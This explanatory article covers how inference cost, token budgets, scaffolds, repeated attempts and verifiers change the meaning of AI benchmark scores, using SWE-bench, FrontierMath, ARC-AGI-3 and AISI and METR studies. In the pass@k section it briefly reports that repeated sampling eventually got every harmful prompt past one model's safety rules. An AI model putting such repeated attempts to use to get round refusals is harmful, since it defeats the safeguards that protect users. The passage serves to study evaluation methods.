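# How inference cost, scaffolding and elicitation effort change the meaning of AI benchmark scores

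## What does a headline benchmark score leave out?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A developer or an outside tester runs a model on the tasks and publishes the percentage it got right. That percentage is the headline score, which launch announcements and newspapers report.

Suppose a tester runs the same model on a benchmark three times, and it scores 40% when the tester spends $1 per task, 60% at $20 and 70% at $1,000. All three scores are accurate, and any of them could be the headline. If the benchmark has 500 tasks, the runs would cost $500, $10,000 and $500,000, so almost anyone could repeat the first, but very few people would repeat the third.

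Even the price doesn't settle what happened. The $1,000 might have paid for one very long attempt at each task. It might equally have paid for fifty $20 attempts, with some procedure picking the best of the fifty, and then it matters a great deal whether that procedure had access to the answer key. (If it did, no customer with a fresh problem could get the same result.)

### How a task gets graded

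SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks. Each task starts from a real issue, usually a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the project's code to resolve it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the human fix, but not the tests. The grader then runs some tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, and others that passed before and should still pass, to catch repairs that break something else. The model fails the task if any test fails.

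FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of 338 original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* sets out the rules for all tiers, of which Tier 4 is the hardest. The model may reason and run Python code within its allowance, then submits a short program that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing.

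The first two versions of the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI benchmark set abstract puzzles. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), so the player has to find out what counts as winning by playing. The score reflects efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize had members of the public play the games, and it compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for the people who finished that level.

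Faulty questions or tests can lower a model's score, and leaked answers can raise it. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models, including its own, could recite the human fix or details of the problem text for certain tasks, evidently because they had seen them in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a new version of FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of the problems. Fixing every question and preventing every leak would still leave the gap between 40% and 70% in the invented example.

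### What is under test

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To open a file or press a button in a game, it needs a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as a triple of procedures, h = (C, U, T). C selects what the model sees at each step, U carries out the model's actions and updates the record of what has happened, and T determines when to stop. An agent is the pair (m, h), a model and a harness, and a benchmark score applies to the pair.

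Testers separately choose a limit on how much work the model can do. Test-time compute, also called "inference compute", is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Models read and write in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one, and developers bill by the token. Epoch AI caps FrontierMath at 1,000,000 tokens a problem, and an earlier scaffold for the benchmark allowed a tenth of that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares a tight cap to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. A score of zero on a problem may mean that the model can't do it or that it ran out of tokens.

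A headline score also leaves out how the request was worded. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists four public programs for running one multiple-choice science test, and no two use the same combination of prompt and settings. The differences hardly matter on so simple a test. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model, its average score moved between 74% and 80%, which is within the noise for 198 questions. Prompts and scaffolds matter much more on tasks where the model has to act over many steps. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores on that benchmark rose significantly when Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models.

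Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts or extra training.

ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much such choices can change a score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports runs on one set of games at six levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts), each in two harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the conversation when it grows long. The twelve scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%.

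Two of those figures became headlines. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave 99.9%. In the trade press, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with the best Standard result. The 99.9% run cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run. Among the six Standard runs, the best was also the cheapest, presumably because more reasoning leads to fewer wasted moves. These are totals for whole runs, so they can't be compared with a price per task. Many real results show the score rising with the price, as in the invented example, but a reader can't assume it.

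The right figure depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it, and it now publishes both scores with labels. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that people read the same score in three ways: as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a property of an agent that somebody might deploy. They hold that only the last reading is well defined, which seems right. They also make the bolder claim that, among models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. The restriction to models of similar ability is needed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's own generic set-up. Two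 months later Astra scored 62.7% without its special adapter, and a better model is the obvious explanation for most of the difference.

To tell the three invented runs apart, then, a reader would have to know:

- the exact version of the model and its reasoning setting
- the limit on tokens or money for each task, and what the run really cost
- how many attempts the model had, who or what chose among them, and whether the model learned along the way that an answer was wrong
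- what tools, memory and time the scaffold allowed, and whether anyone built it with this benchmark in mind
- the prompt
- which tasks the tester used, since testers drop some (OpenAI once ran 477 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified because of problems with its infrastructure).

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, asks for much the same information, plus the computing environment in which the agent runs. Engineers at Anthropic describe how a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Few published scores come with all these details. Zhang and colleagues complain that testers rarely disclose even the harness. When NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments on draft guidance in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to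 emerge".

### Why planners watch benchmarks

The details missing from a score matter to more people than the product's buyers, because developers and regulators also use capability tests to determine whether a system is safe to deploy, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes. Some of them try to decide in advance how they will respond to certain results. Under such a plan, a trigger is an observation that should make an organisation or a government change its AI safety strategy.

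The best-known form of the idea is the if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) illustrates it with expertise in weapons of mass destruction. A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability, such as being able to pass that expertise on to many people. If a model turns out to have it, the developer must put extra protections in place. This appeals to developers because they can skip difficult precautions on models that don't pose the danger. A later Carnegie Endowment piece (2024) counted three companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with fairly detailed frameworks of this kind by December 2024, and sixteen that had announced they would write one.

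A plan like this needs something that people can observe and agree on. Benchmarks are an obvious candidate because they yield a number, testers can rerun them on each new model, and outsiders can often check the result. SWE-bench Verified came out of such planning. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says that the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, and that OpenAI wanted a more reliable measure of it. Repairing a Python library is harmless in itself, so the score matters here as evidence of a more general ability. How well readers can infer that ability from the score depends on how much they know about how the score was produced.

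A reader without that knowledge can make two kinds of mistake. One is to be alarmed by a result that few people could reproduce, or that is weak evidence of what models can do elsewhere. The 70% in the invented example might cross a threshold in a government's plan while remaining out of reach for anyone unwilling to pay $1,000 a task. A result that depends on special engineering can mislead in the same way, even if it is inexpensive. In late July 2026, the ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed Tycho, an agent by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, with 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games for $2,986. Tycho gives a model scaffolding for building a working program of each game, testing that program and planning with it. The best score for any model in ARC Prize's *Results*, which come from a different set of games, was then about 30%. Anyone who took the 100% to mean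 that current models could generally master unfamiliar games would have been wrong at the time, but not five weeks later, when Astra scored 99.9% on games outside the public set with no scaffolding made for the benchmark.

The opposite error is to be reassured by a low score from a weak test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports two problems with the official harness that gave GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, a score that had looked like good evidence that OpenAI's models could not learn a new game as they played. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and it discarded the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored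 48%.

OpenAI chose the settings and has an obvious interest in the higher number. But François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings open to every customer, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

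Which error does more damage depends on whom the planner is worried about. McFadyen and colleagues observe that high-budget results indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, and low-budget results indicate what everyone else could. A government that fears a hostile state's intelligence service should want to know about the 70%, even if reaching it is extremely expensive. If it fears a lone criminal with little money, the 40% at $1 a task is more useful, and 70% would overstate the present danger.

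## How does longer reasoning raise a score?

The simplest way to use more computation on a task is to let a single attempt run longer. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do very little if it must answer a hard question straight away. Writing out the working first allows more computation, and each line becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, and then it only has to add those two numbers.

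Longer reasoning helps only if the reasoning is good. Developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the habits that led to correct answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the model that made this approach famous. In training, o1 learned to break hard steps into easier ones, correct its own mistakes, and try something else when an approach was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, it solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of better training from that of longer reasoning. But OpenAI also ran o1 with different amounts of test-time compute, and its accuracy rose smoothly as the compute increased. The extra reasoning also took time. ARC Prize's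 *OpenAI o1 results* reports that o1 needed 70 hours for 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

An agent can also spend tokens on actions. A coding agent reads some files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, and a higher token limit lets it repeat this more times. Eventually the record of its steps becomes too long for the model to take in at once. Many scaffolds handle this with compaction, in which the model summarizes the earlier steps and continues from the summary. McFadyen and colleagues set their scaffold to compact the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presents the company's first model trained to use compaction to work over millions of tokens in one task.

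### Effort settings and token budgets

An effort setting such as "low" or "high" influences how long a model reasons but doesn't fix the length. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason within budgets such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and added keywords ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". They found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the actual length of the reasoning.

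A token budget, by contrast, is a hard limit. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to impose one, called budget forcing. Once the model has written a set number of thinking tokens, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking, and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. Researchers varied the cut-off to test one model, s1-32B, at many lengths of reasoning, and its performance on reasoning-heavy tasks improved as they raised the limit.

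Agents often run under both kinds of limit. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning each time the scaffold called the model, and between 5 and 30 million tokens for a whole attempt in their main experiment. The limit on the whole attempt counts everything the model reads and writes, so it isn't comparable to a limit on reasoning alone.

The score can also depend on whether the model knows its budget, just as a person starts a job differently with a week to finish it than with a day. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, points out that the first million tokens of a ten-million-token run may therefore differ from a run with a budget of one million. Most published curves come from scoring long runs as if they had stopped earlier, which takes much less compute than a new run at every budget. METR considers it unclear how large an error this introduces.

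### A straight line on a logarithmic chart

When testers plot a model's score against the compute it used, they often get something close to a straight line, provided that each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute by ten. As a formula:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C)

C is the compute or money spent on each task, a is the score at C = 1, and b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in C adds.

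A model that scores 50% at $1 per task and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in spending would score 60% at $10, 70% at $100 and 80% at $1,000. The first 10 points would cost an extra $9 per task, the next 10 another $90 and the last 10 another $900. Each doubling of spending would add about 3 points, which takes an extra $1 per task when starting from $1 and an extra $500 when starting from $500.

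OpenAI's chart for o1 was of this kind. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that such charts seem at first glance to show steady progress, and that the logarithmic axis is easy to miss. On a linear axis, the same line would rise steeply and then flatten.

Why should the line be straight at all? One explanation starts from the way testers draw it. For each attempt i, McFadyen and colleagues record the final score sᵢ and the number of tokens κᵢ at which the model first reached it. The score at a budget of t tokens is then

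S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1[κᵢ ≤ t]

where N is the number of attempts and the last term is 1 if the model got there within t tokens and 0 if it didn't. On a pass-or-fail benchmark this is a running count of successes. If roughly as many tasks need between 1 and 10 million tokens as need between 10 and 100 million, each tenfold increase adds the same number of successes, and the line is straight.

There is some evidence that tasks really are spread out like this. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares 289 cybersecurity and software tasks by the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve each one. The number rose with the time a skilled person would take, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens. (AISI also gives a rule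 of thumb, with thousands of tokens for a minute's work and billions for a week's, which rises much faster than that. Neither is precise enough for setting a budget.)

The line has to flatten at both ends. A score can't exceed 100%, but in the example the line would reach 100% at $100,000 per task and 110% at $1 million. Near the top, few unsolved tasks remain, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. The line can also flatten far below 100% if the model can't solve the remaining tasks at any budget. At the low end, a budget can be too small for even the easiest task, and then a slightly larger one makes no difference.

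Percentages understate improvements near 100%. METR suggests using −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This counts the "number of nines", so 90% gives 1, 99% gives 2 and 99.9% gives 3. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points but removes nine out of ten failures, which matters a great deal to anyone who leaves an agent unsupervised.

How much extra reasoning helps depends on how hard the task is for the model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports that on problems a small model already solved some of the time, extra test-time compute let it beat a model 14 times larger. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute, and that larger models benefit more from each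 token on long, hard tasks.

The line describes one model at several budgets, so it doesn't show that the model that writes the most is the best. In *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study, models with similar accuracy on a task used very different numbers of tokens.

### What larger budgets did for agents

Until late 2025, testers of cybersecurity agents could more or less ignore the budget, because agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, and extra tokens mostly didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released in November 2025 kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and its partner Irregular, a security company, allowed 1,000 turns. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million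 to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, which an ordinary criminal could afford.

McFadyen and colleagues checked whether the same thing happens outside cybersecurity. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in one plain scaffold, with ten attempts at each task. These are the average gains when they went from the top of the usual range of budgets to a much larger one:

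| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

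The two large gains are rough estimates that varied by about 10 points either way, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The models could also submit more than one answer per attempt, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

Gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small, but the study extended their budgets by less than a factor of two because testers already gave agents generous budgets on both. Over the range from 1 to 10 million tokens, AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks. HealthBench scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. A model giving medical advice in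 a conversation can't check its answers this way.

A tight token budget can also make progress look slower. AISI estimates each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon on cybersecurity tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. Older models gained less from the same increase, so the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

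METR, which created the time-horizon metric, found that its own results depended much less on the token budget. In November 2025, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a similar check on Claude Opus 4.5. The researcher suspected that 8 million tokens had been too few, but quadrupling the budget produced almost the same time horizon.

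These results don't necessarily conflict. METR works mainly with software tasks, and it cautions on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If tasks that take humans longer also need more tokens, a suite with few very long tasks will contain few that need an enormous token budget. That seems the most likely explanation for the difference, although the models also differed.

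Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, contains very long tasks. The model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one minor test case. Epoch AI believes the job would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Another attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. A tester who had capped spending at $10, as many software benchmarks do, would have recorded failures on tasks of this size. Even with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, models have not solved the whole benchmark.

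### Stalling and overthinking

Some agents stop making progress long before they use up their token budget. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, in the runs where models learned whether their answers were right, 31% of attempts ended this way and only 0.3% ran out of tokens, so almost none of those failures were due to a limited budget. On TerminalBench, 21% ended in repetition and 13% ran out of tokens, so a larger budget might have helped some attempts succeed.

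METR's transcripts show that an agent can waste the resources it is given. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. In a task that allowed a limited number of queries to a function, it used most of them on an automated script that didn't print the results. MIRI grouped models by release period and found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every period it examined.

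Longer reasoning can also lower a model's accuracy. Gema and colleagues wrote questions whose answer is always two. One, for example, mentions an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits there are. They put irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code between the description and the question. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect when it barely reasoned, but with longer reasoning its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with the probability statements and about 80% with the code. In its written reasoning, it turned to the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details.

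In the study's most dramatic result, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its responses got longer on questions with five mathematical distractors, but only when the model chose its own length. The researchers drew five responses to each question and compared the shorter with the longer ones. A model that has already made a mistake may keep writing, so the error could be causing the length. When the researchers varied the requested budget instead, R1 showed no such drop. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both set-ups, which is better evidence that length itself did harm.

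Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem, and they found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The effect also depends on the model, since OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on the version with Python code when the researchers set the budget. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Before training, a model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 77.1% at only 35–40 tokens. Overthinking therefore looks like a fault that developers can often fix, but a tester can't assume that they have.

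The usual curves hide this fault. The formula for S(t) counts an attempt as a success from the moment it first succeeds, whatever the model does later, so the curve can never go down. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The lower score applies to a user who takes the final answer.

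### When is a fixed-budget score a ceiling?

A tester can make a first check at no extra cost, because the record of a long run also shows what the model had achieved halfway through its budget. McFadyen and colleagues compute the slope at the end of the curve as

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

and treat anything below 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau. Suppose a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million. Then g is about 10, and the published 63% is only a point on a rising curve. A tester with ten times the budget should expect something in the low seventies, if the line holds.

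This slope is very noisy on a small benchmark. Five attempts at each of twelve FrontierMath problems make 60 attempts, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and gives a slope of 5.5. A single lucky run is therefore enough for the curve to count as rising. The evidence from AISI's cybersecurity tasks is stronger. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of 71 tasks, so their scores are best read as lower bounds.

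A score can level off before a model reaches its ceiling, so other causes should be ruled out first. A limit on turns or time may have stopped the agents while they still had tokens left. The scaffold may also be at fault, as when the ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. The case for a ceiling is much stronger if the failed attempts ended with tokens left over and the agent repeating itself, and if the score had already stayed level over a several-fold increase in the token budget. HealthBench comes close to meeting that standard, since all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues still leave open the possibility that another scaffold or grading method would show further gains.

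The budget at which scores stop rising also differs between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving at larger budgets. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, the oldest and the newest of five models both levelled off. The oldest had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while the newest was completing most of the 32 steps. METR checks after each round of testing whether the model had enough tokens, and other testers would need to do the same if they reuse last year's budget on this year's model.

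## What does the best of many attempts show?

A tester can run the same task many times from the same prompt instead of letting one attempt run longer. The attempts differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. The tester can then turn the answers into a score in several ways.

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question ten times. It gives 12 four times, 15 three times, 9 twice and 7 once, and the right answer is 15. Testers report results like this in four ways:

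- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, here about 30%
- pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right, and since three were, the question counts as solved
- majority voting submits the most common answer, 12, and gets the question wrong
- best-of-n submits the answer that some selection method ranks highest, so the result depends on whether the method picks a 15.

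A customer with a new question could use majority voting or best-of-n, but not pass@10, which needs an answer key to choose among the ten attempts.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt at a task has probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a task 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100.

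In practice nobody knows p. The tester makes n attempts, finds that c of them are right, and has to estimate pass@k from those two numbers. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the estimator that most later work uses:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If one of ten attempts was right, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting c/n into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That shortcut is too low on average because it is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the ten with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice. The better estimator needs at least k attempts at every task, so measuring pass@100 takes at least 100 attempts per task.

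A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so it doesn't show how p varies among them. If one model has a p of 0.1 on every task, and another has a p of 0.2 on half the tasks and 0 on the other half, both have a pass@1 of 10%. With 50 attempts per task, the first model would solve more than 99% of the benchmark, but the second can't get past 50% with any number of attempts.

OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra include results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. So Sol must have solved many tasks nearly every time and many others hardly ever, and a fifth attempt would probably have added little. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and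 99.2% within four. It could solve almost every task at least sometimes, so most of its first-attempt failures were due to unreliability.

McFadyen and colleagues measured reach and reliability separately. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five attempts solved it, so a single lucky success was not enough. They measured reliability by how often the model solved the tasks within its reach. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on all except HealthBench. A rise in pass@1 can come from greater reach or greater reliability, while pass@k at a large k mostly reflects reach.

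### Ten thousand attempts at a problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran models up to 10,000 times on each problem. The title refers to the idea that a monkey typing at random forever would eventually produce Shakespeare. Similarly, any model that gives every possible text some chance of being produced would score 100% with unlimited attempts, so a pass@k score can't be interpreted without knowing k, the number of attempts allowed.

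Small models made some of the sharpest gains. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. Some of that 57% is probably luck, since the grader checks only the final answer and 10,000 guesses can cover many small whole numbers. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct-answer solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to grade-school problems, and over 90% followed valid steps. This suggests that Llama's right answers were mostly not luck, but it is weaker evidence about Pythia-160M, which is a fiftieth of the size and was tested on harder problems. Repeated attempts did not help any Pythia model on the programming problems, where all of them scored zero even after 10,000.

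The best-known result in the paper comes from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repair tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and cost $51.

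These comparisons overstate the practical benefit of repeated attempts, though, because an issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's hidden tests. A programmer with a new bug report usually has no such tests. Matching the 56% in practice would require someone to recognize the right repair among 250, whereas the 43% system was scored on the one repair it submitted.

Across a whole benchmark, the gains from repetition often follow a simple curve:

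−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. Once the model has solved most problems, the left-hand side is roughly the share still unsolved. The curve is a power law, so this share falls slowly. If b is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noticed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this power law is odd. On any one task, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt. This is exponential decay, which is much faster than a power law. They checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules, and each one followed the exponential curve.

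The average improves slowly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark. The average share unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. If p were 0.5 for every task, pass@1 would also be 50%, but 10 attempts would leave only about 0.1% unsolved. In the mixed benchmark, the easy tasks are solved early and the remaining ones have a very small p. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an average that improved faster than any power law. This fits the theory, because every harmful prompt got through within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no such tail of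 very hard tasks.

It is hard to extend a pass@k curve beyond the attempts actually made, because a task the model rarely solves can look like one it can never solve. A task with a success rate of p = 0.001 per attempt will fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the tail by fitting a distribution to the success rates on all the tasks. On artificial data, this recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve, and it did well even when the assumed distribution was wrong. With real models, the estimate is still a guess about tasks that nobody has seen the model solve.

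### Choosing an answer without the key

Brown and colleagues also tried to pick out the right answers to the mathematics problems without the answer key, using majority voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the share of problems for which a method picked the right answer rose by at most 0.91 percentage points, from 40.50% to 41.41%. At 10,000 attempts, that method failed to pick a right answer that was among the attempts for more than half the problems.

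Voting stalls because extra attempts only make it more certain which answer is the most common. If the model in the opening example really gives 12 with probability 40% and 15 with probability 30%, then the wrong answer, 12, is almost certain to win a vote over 10,000 attempts.

A verifier, which judges whether an attempt is correct, can rescue a rare right answer, provided that it hardly ever accepts a wrong one. Take a task with p = 0.02 and a verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 20 are right and 980 are wrong. The verifier accepts all 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 20 times out of 69, or 29% of the time. In general, if f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts,

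P(right, given accepted) = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With 100 attempts, pass@100 is 87% and the verifier is almost certain to accept something, but what it accepts is still right only 29% of the time. Reducing f from 5% to 0.1% would raise that 29% to 95%. Adding a second verifier with the same error rate instead would raise it to 89%, but only if the two made unrelated mistakes, so running the same tests twice would not help.

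For a proof checker such as Lean, f is effectively zero, because the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. More attempts therefore produce more valid proofs, although the user still has to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. Software tests fall somewhere in between, since a program can pass all of them and still contain a bug.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much this matters on two sets of short programming tasks, each with its original tests and a much more thorough set. They used the original tests as the verifier and the thorough ones to decide whether a program was correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. Some models' accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of repeated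 attempts would let those models catch up with it.

They also assigned a reward of 1 for each correct program and a penalty for each faulty one that was accepted. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because later attempts happen only on tasks the model has kept failing, where an accepted program is more likely to be faulty. When the penalty exceeded the reward, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

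These results all come from 2024 models, and a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. The numbers probably don't apply to current models, which have a much higher p on such tasks. But the limit still applies whenever a model rarely solves a task and its verifier makes mistakes.

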